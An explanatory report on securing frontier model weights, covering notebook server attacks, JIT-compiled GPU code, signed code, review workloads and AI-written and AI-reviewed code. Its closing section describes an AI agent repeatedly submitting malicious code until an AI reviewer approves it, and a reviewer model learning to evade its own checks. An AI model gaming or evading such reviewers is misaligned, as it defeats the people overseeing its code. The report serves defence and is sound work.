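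The best-documented recent attacks exploited marimo. On 8 April 2026 its developers disclosed that the notebook's built-in terminal skipped the login check that other connections went through, so anyone who could reach the server could open a shell. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack on its decoy servers came 9 hours and 41 minutes later, although nobody had published a working exploit. The attacker later found and copied a file of cloud credentials in less than three minutes. Another 125 internet addresses probed the decoys in the first 12 hours without exploiting the flaw.

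*Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a second attacker, who took cloud credentials from a notebook host and used one of them to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's secret store. The key gave access to a bastion, a gateway machine into a private network. The whole sequence took eight seconds, but only because the attacker had already spent about four hours writing and debugging Python scripts on the host. An allowlist that approved Python and the shell would have blocked little of this.

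### Setting up a notebook server

The first step is to **keep the notebook server off the open network**. It should accept connections only from its own machine, and researchers should reach it through an encrypted SSH tunnel or a proxy that checks their login. The San Diego Supercomputer Center built such a proxy because its policies treat a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account" (*The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025)).

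A tunnel is simpler for a few people, but a proxy suits a company better because it can require the company's normal login and a hardware key. It can also check logins where the notebook software fails to. A proxy that required a login for every connection would have stopped outsiders from reaching marimo's open terminal. Jupyter's token should stay on behind the proxy, since other users of the same machine may be able to connect locally.

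Administrators also have to find notebook servers that researchers started themselves. Jupyter is a Python package, so the allowlist may not distinguish launching it from any other use of Python. Scanning for programs that accept network connections is a more reliable way to find these servers.

**Each user needs an isolated server**, with its own storage and its own container or virtual machine. JupyterHub, which starts and manages notebook servers for groups, doesn't provide enough isolation by itself. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* describes the intended users as "semi-trusted" and warns that the default configuration isn't suitable for untrusted ones. A company should assume that an intruder will take over a researcher's account, and therefore configure JupyterHub for untrusted users.

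Each server should have its own web domain, so that the browser can keep one user's pages away from another's. JupyterHub leaves server sharing off by default, and it should stay off unless those domains are in place. Separate folders on one shared server are a poor substitute. Shodan's *CVE-2026-5422* describes a faulty boundary check in Jupyter Server 2.17.0 that could let a user read and change files in neighbouring folders.

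**Credentials should be short-lived and narrow.** Each session can start with a new credential that is valid for one hour and only for one project's data. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but it would not have stopped the eight-second attack. Stopping that requires a credential without permission to fetch anything useful, which is why Sysdig recommends that a notebook's credentials should not be able to read a bastion's key.

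A notebook session should not have an identity that can read frontier weights, even briefly. If a researcher needs answers from a frontier model, the notebook can send questions to a service that returns only text. Administrators should also check for indirect access, because a notebook that can launch arbitrary jobs under an account that can read the weights can use those jobs to read them.

Finally, **administrators should choose the Jupyter extensions**, because extensions can run code in the browser or on the server. JupyterLab can use a list to restrict which ones users install, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-42266* (2026) reported that versions before 4.5.7 didn't enforce the list correctly. This matters most where the notebook kernel and terminal are disabled or run elsewhere, because a user with an ordinary notebook can install packages anyway.

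The simplest choice is to build approved extensions into the server's image and make the extension manager read-only:

```
c.LabApp.extension_manager = 'readonly'
```

Corgea's *CVE-2026-42266* lists this setting as a workaround for servers that can't be updated yet, and warns that filtering packages through a company proxy is not enough. If the installed files are also read-only, a notebook cell can't change them.

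### Recording what each cell ran

A log of program launches shows a day of notebook work as a single Python process. To reconstruct what a researcher or intruder did, a company needs a record of the text of each cell that was run, with the user, time and session. Cao found that Jupyter's existing logs mostly track usability and performance, and proposed building an audit tool into the notebook kernel.

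A logger inside the notebook kernel can record code just before it runs, and Python's audit hooks can record other events, but a hostile cell could disable both. A relay between the Jupyter server and the kernel is harder to tamper with if it runs outside the user's container. The relay must be the only way to reach the kernel, or code inside the session could bypass it. The best arrangement combines the relay with the logger.

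Jupyter's command history can't replace a relay's log because a request can tell the notebook kernel not to store its code in the history. A "silent" request also suppresses the usual broadcast of output. The relay has to record these requests too, along with the `user_expressions` field, which holds further code for the kernel to evaluate. It also has to record debugging messages, which travel on a different channel. The built-in terminal doesn't use the notebook kernel, so administrators should log it separately or turn it off.

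A cell log may not show what the code does, because a cell may contain only one line that calls a function in another file. A company therefore also needs records of opened files and network connections. The log will also collect passwords that people type into notebooks, which makes it worth stealing, so few people should be able to read it.

### Three ways to keep interactive work

**Restricting notebooks to small models** lets researchers keep working the way they like. They can run any code and see results immediately, because the machine holds no frontier weights. But some findings don't carry over to a larger model, and some behavior doesn't appear in a small one at all. A researcher may spend a week on an idea and then have to repeat much of the work at full scale.

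**Notebooks that submit reviewed jobs** let researchers use frontier models without giving a live session access to the weights. Researchers develop the code on a small model and submit it for review. An approved job then runs elsewhere and returns a limited result. If each review took 30 minutes, ten successive attempts would mean five hours of waiting, compared with perhaps ten minutes in an ordinary notebook. Approving a job once and letting researchers change a few numerical settings without another review would avoid most of those waits.

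Turning a notebook into a job also takes work, because users can run cells in any order and a result may depend on a variable from a cell they have since deleted. Siddik and colleagues cite a finding that about 36 percent of notebooks on GitHub had been run out of order. The researcher has to rewrite such a notebook as a script that runs from top to bottom, which at least makes the experiment easier to repeat.

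**Notebooks inside an isolated network** let researchers explore a frontier model directly, which may be valuable for studying its inner workings. Researchers lose ordinary internet access, including access to new packages and outside AI assistants, and may have to wait for approval to export a chart. This option has the weakest control over code, because unapproved cells run beside the weights and security depends on restricting what leaves the network. It is also incompatible with a ban on interactive coding near the weights at SL5.

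For most work, a company should combine the first two options. The isolated notebook makes sense only for a small group whose experiments need live access, and only if the company accepts protection below SL5.

### Signs that a notebook session has gone wrong

Unexpected child processes are often the first sign that something is wrong. A notebook kernel may have good reason to start a compiler or a package installer, so alerting on every new process would produce too many false alarms. A shell is much more suspicious if administrators have turned the terminal off, and so is an SSH client in a session that doesn't need to contact other machines. A process that keeps running after its notebook session ends is also worth investigating.

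**Outbound connections** can reveal what an intruder does next. In both marimo attacks, the intruder looked for credentials first. Sysdig advises defenders to watch for sequences of events, such as a request to a secret store followed by a connection to a bastion, because the typing varies between attackers. Sysdig had also planted a file to trick AI agents into revealing themselves. The second marimo attacker, apparently a human working without AI, read the file twice without triggering it.

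Sessions idle for days keep data and possibly credentials in memory, and they may still be running software that has since received a security fix. Jupyter reports when each server was last active, so administrators can close idle sessions automatically. Closing a session erases the researcher's variables, which might take hours to rebuild. A warning and an easy way to save intermediate results make an idle limit of, say, 12 hours more tolerable. A long calculation should not count as idle just because nobody has typed anything.

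The cell log can also help detect code that bypassed the logger. If the notebook kernel opens files or contacts other machines when no logged cell is running, such code may be the cause, but so may a harmless background task that an earlier cell started.

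## Controlling machine code that is generated while a job runs

A notebook cell or an approved script can also produce new machine code as it runs, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. Machine learning relies on it for speed. A training job may generate dozens of small programs for the graphics processor (GPU), none of which existed when an administrator approved Python.

### From a Python function to GPU code

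PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, which is called eager mode. A researcher can add `torch.compile` to a function to have PyTorch compile it as a whole. Compilation starts when the job first calls the function, and the job waits until it finishes, according to ezyang (2025), in *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*. On an Nvidia GPU, the process is roughly as follows:

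1. PyTorch reads the Python function and records its operations as a graph, an intermediate form that shows which calculation feeds into which.
2. For training, PyTorch adds the calculations that work out how each weight should change.
3. Inductor, PyTorch's default compiler, combines neighbouring operations into GPU kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. It writes them in Triton, a Python-like language from OpenAI.
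4. Triton turns each GPU kernel into machine code for the installed type of GPU and saves it in a file called a cubin.
5. If a GPU kernel has several possible versions, PyTorch times them and keeps the fastest. This step is called autotuning.
6. The job passes the machine code to Nvidia's driver, which loads it onto the GPU.

Researchers also write GPU kernels in Triton themselves, and these go straight to step 4.

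A job can also generate code for the CPU (host code). Inductor writes C++ for the parts of a model that run on the CPU, and a C++ compiler turns it into a shared library that Python loads. Triton GPU kernels used to need a generated C++ launcher, but according to PyTorch, a ready-made launcher is now the default. Meta introduced it to save time, but it also reduces the amount of new host code to control.

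The launch check covers the C++ compiler and Nvidia's assembler, but not the code they produce.

### Caches that supply code to later jobs

Compiling is slow, so PyTorch saves the results and reuses them. By default, it stores them in a folder under `/tmp` whose name includes the username (Ulgen, 2024, *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*).

| What the cache holds | What happens when a later job uses it |
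|---|---|
| Compiled graphs, saved with pickle | Python follows the pickle file's instructions |
| Generated Python files and C++ libraries | The ordinary processor runs them |
| Cubin files | The GPU runs them |
| Autotuning results | PyTorch picks a version of the GPU kernel |

Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore choose code that later jobs will run. PyTorch checks that an entry matches the job's PyTorch version, Triton version and GPU, which prevents errors but doesn't establish who made the entry. PyTorch computes the hash that identifies an entry from the compiler's inputs, so an attacker can replace the compiled code without changing the hash.

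Sharing a cache makes the problem worse. *Compile Time Caching Configuration* (Ulgen and Larsen) describes settings that let several users share one folder, or a whole cluster share a Redis database. When a job finds an entry in Redis, it saves a copy on the local disk, and later runs on that machine use the copy. To remove a malicious entry, administrators therefore have to delete it from Redis and clear the local cache on every machine that might have fetched it.

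People also copy caches between machines as ordinary files. The instructions for SGLang, a program for serving language models, are to generate the cache on one machine and copy the folder to the others.

### Memory that is writable or executable, but not both

The usual defence against new machine code on an ordinary processor is to forbid any page of memory from being both writable and executable. The operating system can enforce this because each page has separate permissions for reading, writing and executing. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a program often begins by writing machine code into its memory as if it were data, and the processor won't run that code unless the memory is executable.

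A program could get around a simple version of this rule by writing the code first and making the memory executable afterwards. SELinux therefore requires a process to have the execmem permission to make memory executable if it isn't backed by a file, or to make a private copy of a file both writable and executable (Smalley, in *Remove execmem permission from domain, add to appdomain*). In 2004, Smalley proposed tightening the check to control executable memory whose contents had never gone through a file permission check.

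Windows has a similar protection called Arbitrary Code Guard. Microsoft's *Exploit protection reference* explains that Windows stops a protected program from allocating new executable memory or making existing memory executable. The program can then run machine code only from its own file and the libraries it loads.

A JIT compiler has to do what these rules forbid, so administrators make exceptions. In 2013, Android's developers removed execmem from all processes by default, but restored it for apps in the same change because Android's JIT compiler needed it. On Linux, the SELinux setting that denies execmem is off by default, and ATO Pathways' *Configure the deny_execmem SELinux Boolean* warns that turning it on can break Firefox and graphical login screens.

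Research software has the same conflict. Numba compiles Python functions for the CPU and writes the machine code straight into memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* lists JIT-compiled code among the things IPE cannot verify, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. An execmem exception for a Python job covers the whole process, so every library the job imports gets the same permission as the compiler.

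Red Hat describes a safer way to write a JIT compiler. The program maps the same memory at two addresses, one writable and one executable, so an attacker must find two random addresses instead of one. This makes the compiler harder to hijack, but it doesn't limit what the compiler itself can write.

Microsoft moved the Edge browser's JIT compiler into a separate, sandboxed process. That process compiles a page's JavaScript and places the code in the browser process, which Arbitrary Code Guard prevents from creating machine code itself (Microsoft, 2017). This redesign takes a lot of work. Firefox needs the same split before it can use Arbitrary Code Guard, and Mozilla still had not closed the request for this change eight years after it was filed.

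### Why the memory rule doesn't cover GPU kernels

These protections apply only to memory from which the CPU executes code. A cubin file is just data to the CPU. The job reads the file, and the driver copies it into the GPU's own memory. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, where the host copies the compiled code for each operation to the chip, then queues tasks that point to it.

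Even if a company denied execmem to every process on a machine, the GPU would still run any GPU kernel it received. Similarly, forbidding execution from `/tmp` would block a generated C++ library there but not a cubin file.

A malicious GPU kernel can do less than a malicious Python script. It can't open files, and on most systems it can't make network connections by itself. But it can read weights in the GPU's memory and copy some of them into a result, which approved host code might then save or send elsewhere.

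### Where to compile

The most secure option is to **compile ahead of time** on another machine and sign the result, so that the job doesn't need a compiler. PyTorch already supports this for inference through AOTInductor. In August 2025 ezyang wrote that PyTorch's developers were working on an equivalent for training.

A job may still meet an input size that nobody prepared for and try to compile again. PyTorch can turn this into an error:

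```
torch._dynamo.config.error_on_recompile = True
```

In testing, the setting helps engineers see which versions are missing. Any Python code in the job can switch it off, so it isn't a security control. The software that loads GPU code has to reject unsigned files. That check works only if all the host code is approved too, because hostile code in the same process could skip it and call the driver directly.

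For code that changes more often, a company can run **a trusted compile service**. The job sends its code to the service, which compiles and signs it, much as Edge's separate process does for JavaScript. PyTorch suits this approach because it already has worker processes that compile Triton code and pass the results back. Those workers run under the researcher's own account, so a company would have to move them to a separate, sandboxed machine. The service should accept only source code that has passed the company's approval process, because otherwise the signature shows only where the code was compiled.

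**A protected cache** is easier to add to existing jobs. A trusted build job fills the cache, and research jobs can read it but not change it. PyTorch's Mega-Cache feature packs multiple caches into one archive, so the company has only one file to sign. Jobs must verify the signature before they open the archive, because opening it can run code. If an entry is missing, the job should stop instead of compiling the missing code itself.

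None of these controls suits a researcher who rewrites a GPU kernel every few minutes. That work should use ordinary JIT compilation on machines that hold no frontier weights. As with notebooks, some problems will appear only at the full model's size.

### What compilation costs

Banning compilation altogether would slow research. According to ezyang, `torch.compile` typically makes a model run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as eager mode. At that rate, a training run that takes ten days with `torch.compile` would take 15 to 20 days without it. Teams that already write their fastest GPU kernels by hand would lose less.

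Compilation can also take a long time. PyTorch reports that some of Meta's recommendation models took an hour or more to compile with an empty cache. One run that Meta analysed took 1,826 seconds, about 30 minutes, to compile. Inductor accounted for 68 percent of that, much of it spent waiting for Triton, and autotuning for another 13 percent. Over about a year, Meta cut the compile time of one of its largest models from around 3,000 seconds to just under 500, partly by reusing more cached results and trying fewer versions of each GPU kernel.

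JIT compilation normally happens on the training cluster, where the GPUs sit idle until it finishes. If 1,000 GPUs are idle for 500 seconds, the company loses about 139 GPU-hours each time a job starts with an empty cache. Compiling in advance on a smaller machine would avoid most of that loss, so for large runs it could be cheaper as well as more secure.

Caches of compiled code are also worth protecting rather than turning off. Replicate, which runs models for customers, reports that reusing compiled code cut one image model's start-up time from about 150 seconds to 70, and another's from about 400 to 150.

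### Signed GPU code in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on defences against the most capable states, has proposed a much stricter rule. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March, would allow only signed code to run on the AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in a weight enclave, an isolated environment for frontier weights. The rule covers operator binaries, the compiled code for single operations such as matrix multiplication. The accelerator would have to check the signatures itself, so that an intruder who controls the host can't skip the check.

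The draft also requires all code to be tested and signed before it enters the enclave. This effectively rules out ordinary JIT compilation there, because the compiler generates the code only while the program is running.

Current hardware falls short of this. The draft calls for the accelerator to control memory isolation and code verification, but on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs both depend on a protected environment in the host's processor. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. New security features take years to reach a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to tell manufacturers what they need while new designs are still at an early stage. They list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

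### Composition attacks

Even if every operation must be signed, an intruder can steal weights through a composition attack, which combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, a model needs one signed operation that copies numbers between parts of the accelerator's memory, and another that sends finished results to the host. An intruder who controls the host could use the first to copy weights into the space reserved for results, and the second to send them to the host.

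Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible defences. One is to have the accelerator check the whole sequence of operations, as Dhar and colleagues did with Ascend-CC, a modified version of the software on Huawei's Ascend 910A chip:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operator binaries. The owner also uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for the binaries in their approved order. Any change to a binary or to the order would produce a different code.
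2. The host copies the encrypted files to the chip and queues the tasks. Each task includes the address of the binary it will run.
3. The party that supplies the input data uses its own key to authenticate the list of addresses and the approved order.
4. When the host gives the command to start, the chip cuts off the host's access to the model and the task queue.
5. The chip compares the queued addresses with the authenticated list, then decrypts the binaries and checks their contents and order.
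6. If everything matches, the chip decrypts the weights and runs the tasks. Otherwise it stops.

Dhar and colleagues found that the checks and encryption generally added less than 0.1 percent to inference time on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A model with 125 million parameters took 16 percent longer on a 50-token input, but less than 1 percent longer on an input of about 2,000 tokens. They didn't measure training, and their design doesn't protect against side channels, such as information leaked by how long an operation takes.

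Ascend-CC would be harder to use for research. It confirms that the approved sequence of operations ran, but somebody still has to decide whether that sequence is safe, and new experiments often change it. Eager mode is a particular problem because PyTorch sends each operation as the program reaches it, so there is no complete sequence to approve beforehand. A company would also need to make sure the check covers which data each operation reads and writes. Otherwise, an intruder might keep the approved order but point a copy operation at the weights. Dhar and colleagues also had to change the chip's firmware, which an AI company can't normally do with GPUs it buys from Nvidia.

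The other defence is to allow only verified fused GPU kernels. Each one combines several operations, which leaves an intruder fewer pieces to rearrange. Reviewers would have to establish that no fused kernel leaks data, either alone or in combination with others. Companies could do this without waiting for chip manufacturers, but Thiergart and colleagues expect it to make the companies' software more complex. A small change to one operation could also mean verifying the whole fused kernel again.

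Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either defence is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Inference looks the easiest because a model server keeps repeating the same operations. Interpretability is probably the hardest because researchers often need to copy values out of the model, and a check would have to distinguish that from theft.

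### How many files one GPU kernel can become

A company might want to sign one GPU kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. This case is realistic because researchers often experiment with attention. The number of public projects using FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates GPU kernels for new kinds of attention, rose from 125 in January 2025 to 632 in August 2025.

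The company needs the GPU kernel for four input lengths, two number formats and two types of GPU, with separate versions for running the model and for calculating the weight changes in training. These figures are assumptions, but none is unusual. The company would have to sign 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 compiled files.

The total depends heavily on how PyTorch handles input lengths. By default, it compiles code for the exact length of the first input. When a later input has a different length, it tries to compile a version that works for any length. Engineers can also request that version from the start.

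| How PyTorch handles the four lengths | Files to sign |
|---|---|
| A separate version for each length | 32 |
| One fixed version, then a flexible one | 16 |
| A flexible version from the start | 8 |

A flexible version may run more slowly, so a company might accept 32 files for a GPU kernel that takes up much of a long training run.

Autotuning adds compiled files but no extra signatures. If PyTorch tries ten candidates for each of the 32 versions, it compiles 320 files, and the company signs only the 32 fastest. The company has to time the candidates on the same type of GPU that will run the code, but it doesn't need the real weights, because random numbers of the same size and format take about as long to process. It can therefore do all the autotuning outside the enclave.

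Every edit to the GPU kernel produces 32 new files, so a researcher who makes five edits in a day would create 160 files to sign. If the researcher instead works on a machine without frontier weights and submits only the final version, the company can sign a single document that lists the hashes of that version's 32 files.

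## Signing research code without stopping research

How much a signature says about a GPU kernel or a Python script depends on what the signer checked first.

A company might want to know which employee submitted a training script, whether a second person reviewed it, whether a trusted build system produced the finished files from the reviewed source, and whether the script is safe to run beside the weights. Signed records let a computer check the first three. Assessing safety takes judgement, and a valid review record shows only that a colleague approved the script, who may have missed a line that leaks the weights.

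### Valid signatures on malicious code

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files for TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The files carried valid provenance, a signed record of the source and build that produced them. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind an open standard for such records, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran it with too many privileges. This let their code plant malicious files in a cache that the release job later used. When the release job ran, the malicious code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

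The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. A simpler check might have caught the attack within minutes, because new packages appeared even though both release jobs failed.

At SLSA Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs a record of how it was built. Level 3 also isolates builds, so one can't tamper with a cache that another uses or reach the signing key. A company that signs research code needs Level 3, because its build system runs code from hundreds of people and their AI agents. RAND asks for SLSA Level 3 for all software at SL4, but warns that a package can meet the standard while its dependencies don't. Stolen signing keys are a separate risk. A company can also check a build by independently rebuilding it from the same source.

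Anthropic reported in 2025 that it uses the SLSA framework in its build pipeline. It also requires signed commits (saved snapshots of a project's code) in repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, with extra reviews for some changes. It didn't say whether everyday research code has to follow the same rules.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

The fullest public description of such a system comes from Google, which runs its services on a cluster manager called Borg. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks software before it can use sensitive data. Google last updated the description in May 2024, so some details may have changed. A normal deployment works like this:

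1. An engineer submits a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. An isolated build system compiles the code. It signs provenance that lists the source, the dependencies, the build settings and the hashes of the finished files.
3. The build system's output goes into a container image. A configuration file names the image and the job's arguments.
4. Somebody asks Borg to run the job under a service identity, the account through which it reaches data and other services.
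5. Borg's controller asks BAB whether the code and configuration meet the policy for that identity.
6. If they do, the controller issues the job's credentials and starts it. Otherwise the job doesn't start, even if the person who asked has permission to deploy it.

The policy is attached to the identity a job runs under, so the same program can run freely in a test but fail the check in a job that reads user data. By default, Google must be able to trace the code to its source, and it keeps that source for at least 18 months. The code and configuration must also come from the company's repository, which generally means somebody reviewed them. Policy changes need a review too.

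An AI company could adapt this by configuring its weight storage to accept requests only from identities with a strict policy. A researcher could still run an unapproved script elsewhere, but the script would have no credentials for the weights.

BAB checks running jobs again at least once a day, since a policy may change after a job starts. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners so they can deal with it. A training run can last for weeks, so if a job has access to weights, it would be safer to let its credentials expire unless it passes the check again.

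In an emergency, an engineer can override the check and run unreviewed code, but must give a reason. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. RAND is stricter about code that affects the security of weights. From SL3, at least two people must approve every update, and no "force submit" feature may bypass this. That seems right for a weight server, because in an outage the company can usually return to the last approved version or, if that fails, switch the server off.

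### Google's exception for machine learning

Google acknowledges that some work isn't suited to human review before deployment, and its first example is the iterative development of machine learning code. It says "alternative controls" make up for the missing review but doesn't describe them. An AI company that copies BAB therefore gets a proven design for its model servers but very little guidance on how to control its researchers' code.

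BAB has a useful middle setting for services without access to sensitive data. Their policies can require only that code be auditable, meaning that Google can trace it to a saved copy of the source even if nobody reviewed it. Google doesn't say whether it uses this setting for machine learning, but it would suit experiments on small models. The company's systems could sign each run automatically and record the researcher's name and the exact code, so nobody would have to wait. The signature wouldn't stop a malicious script, but investigators could later find out what ran and whose account submitted it.

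### What to sign

A company can sign code in units of different sizes:

| Unit | What the signature covers | Main drawback for research |
|---|---|---|
| File | One script or module | A job can need thousands of signatures |
| Commit | All the code in one version of a project | It leaves out Python and the installed libraries |
| Container image | The project, Python and the libraries together | Rebuilding the image after every edit is slow |

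Signing individual files fits the checks built into Linux and Windows, which examine one file at a time. But it doesn't show that the files belong together, so an attacker could combine an approved script with an older approved module that contains a known flaw.

A mixture of the other two works better for research. The company signs an image that contains Python and the libraries, and updates it every week or so. Researchers keep their code in a repository and sign each commit. A small launcher inside the image fetches the right commit and checks its signature before running it, so editing code doesn't require a new image.

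A researcher's signature on a commit shows who submitted it, but it shouldn't count as approval. A separate service should sign the approval, using a key that no researcher can reach. The service can automatically approve routine changes if the commit came from the company's repository, the tests passed and the edit stayed within the experiment's folder. Any change to how code reads the weights or what it sends out should require a person's approval.

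**Arguments and configuration** need their own rule, because the same signed program can behave very differently under different settings. Google reviews changes to arguments just as it reviews code. Researchers would find that exhausting, so the company could instead approve a range for each number and a fixed list of choices for everything else. It would have to set the ranges carefully, because a training script that harmlessly saves ten values per step for a chart might copy the model if it were set to save ten billion.

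### A signed launcher that accepts unsigned code

Suppose a company signs its launcher but lets researchers tell it which script to run. A researcher submits a job with the argument `/shared/experiments/current.py`:

1. The cluster verifies the launcher's signature.
2. It confirms that a reviewer has approved the argument.
3. The launcher opens the file, and Python runs whatever the file contains that afternoon.

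Both checks pass, although nobody has approved the code. This is the same problem as `sh script.sh`, with a signed launcher in place of the shell. Reviewing the command-line argument doesn't help, because the contents of the file it names can change.

The job request therefore has to identify the code by its contents. It might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
image:          sha256:91c4...
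commit:         7be20f...
learning_rate:  0.0003
```

The launcher fetches that exact commit, confirms that the approval service has signed it and runs it from read-only storage. It also has to block the other routes in the inventory, such as package installs and pickle files, and ignore environment settings that add folders to Python's search path.

An auditor can test whether the signatures cover scripts in a few minutes by changing one harmless line in an approved script and resubmitting the job without a new approval. If the changed line runs, the signatures protect only the launcher.

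### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each start 20 runs a day, and a person has to approve every run. At two minutes each, the 4,000 daily reviews would take 133 hours, or a full day's work for 17 people. At 15 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours and 125 people. The reviewers would need to understand machine learning, so in the second case the company would have to find 125 experts on top of its 200 researchers.

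Even if a reviewer were always free, a researcher who waited for each approval would also lose 40 minutes a day if reviews took two minutes, or five hours if they took 15.

Now suppose that only 5 percent of runs use code that touches frontier weights, and the company reviews only those:

| Runs that need review | Reviews a day | At 2 minutes each | At 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 133 hours (17 reviewers) | 1,000 hours (125 reviewers) |
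| Only those that touch frontier weights | 200 | 7 hours (1 reviewer) | 50 hours (6 or 7 reviewers) |

The average researcher would then wait for one review a day. If two people had to approve each run, all the reviewer counts would double, but 13 reviewers for 200 researchers would still be affordable.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent. At 20 percent, the company would need 25 reviewers for 15-minute reviews. Moving experiments to smaller models could therefore save more reviewer time than rushing the reviews. Two minutes is enough to check a changed line or two, but probably not to work out whether a new loss function could leak the weights.

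### RAND's 24-hour wait

At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the weight interface, the code through which other programs use the weights. The delay gives several people a chance to see and block the change. Without it, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

Two approvals may not be enough without a delay. The attackers behind the October LiteLLM release had two engineers' access, so they could perhaps have supplied both approvals themselves. A waiting period would have given the real engineers time to notice, if they received an alert. A change proposed on Friday evening could still go through unnoticed by Saturday evening, so a company should count only working days toward the 24 hours or assign someone to check at weekends.

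The wait adds no reviewer hours, but it would slow research severely if applied too widely. If every run had to wait, 20 experiments that each built on the last would take at least 20 days instead of one. Even if the rule covered only the 5 percent of runs that touch frontier weights, ten successive attempts at such a run would take ten days.

RAND's rule is much narrower, since an experiment that uses the existing interface doesn't have to wait. If engineers change the interface twice a week, only those two changes are delayed. This gives the company a good reason to keep the interface small and stable, but also a temptation to make it so flexible that nobody needs to change it. An interface that accepts any loss function would spare researchers the wait, but it would have the same flaw as the launcher that accepts any script.

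### Code written by AI

AI has made it much easier to write code than to review it. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more counting scripts and experimental code, which are closer to what researchers routinely run. Google (2026) said in April that AI generated and engineers approved 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn.

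The volume of code to review has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the extra code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. That figure counts all text from Codex and ChatGPT, so only part of it is code.

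If the review load in the example grew eightfold, reviewing only the code that touches weights, at 15 minutes per review, would take 400 hours a day and 50 reviewers. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used data from 718 firms, also found that reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision after firms adopted coding agents.

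AI agents also make it less clear who submitted a change. If an agent can use a researcher's signing key, a signed commit no longer shows that the researcher has even seen the code. Agents should have their own keys, and the record should name the person who gave the agent its task.

A rule requiring someone other than the author to approve a change also needs updating. If the company treats the agent as the author, a researcher could ask for code and then approve it with no second person involved, so the researcher should count as the author. At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch. A draft of SLSA's requirements defines a trusted person as a human and puts automation in a separate category, so an AI reviewer couldn't be one of the two.

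### Code reviewed by AI

AI reviewers can do some of the extra work. OpenAI uses one on every proposed change to its code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms than a model given only the changed lines. It comments on 36 percent of the changes that OpenAI's cloud coding agent writes alone. Authors alter their code in response to 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes.

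Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the automated review would have been an improvement, but it would still have missed most of them.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. This is sensible for ordinary software, but for code that touches frontier weights, a company should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer leaks. A missed leak could expose the whole model, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to deal with.

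Measured error rates for LLM code reviewers vary a lot between studies. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their specifications and found that the models often rejected correct ones. A later replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), averaged those results and reported a false-rejection rate of 42 percent when the model gave only a verdict. With six reviewers and audited test programs, the replication found a rate of 10.6 percent, which rose to 16 percent when the reviewers also had to explain their verdict and suggest a fix. The reviewers wrongly accepted about 1 percent of faulty programs.

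Even the lower rate would be a nuisance if the AI reviewer could block runs. In the example, 3,800 runs a day don't touch frontier weights. If all of them were harmless and the reviewer wrongly rejected 10.6 percent, it would stop about 400 a day, or two for each researcher. On machines without frontier weights, the reviewer should flag suspicious code but let the run continue.

The 1 percent figure is encouraging, but it comes from programs with ordinary mistakes, and an attacker would design code to look correct. An attacker can also keep trying. If each malicious attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of approval, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. An AI agent could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. Repeated rejections of one account's code should therefore alert a person, and the reviewer shouldn't explain its objections in detail until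 someone has looked into the rejections.

Another risk is that a model reviewing its own code may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model, and in one test the reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. The test used only bugs that people had already identified, so it didn't cover bugs that both people and the model had missed.

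Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They cannot measure this directly, but report that the reviewer has stayed about as effective so far. A reviewer from another company may miss different problems, though models trained on similar data could still miss some of the same ones. Using one also means sending it the code, which an AI company may be unwilling to do with its most secret research.

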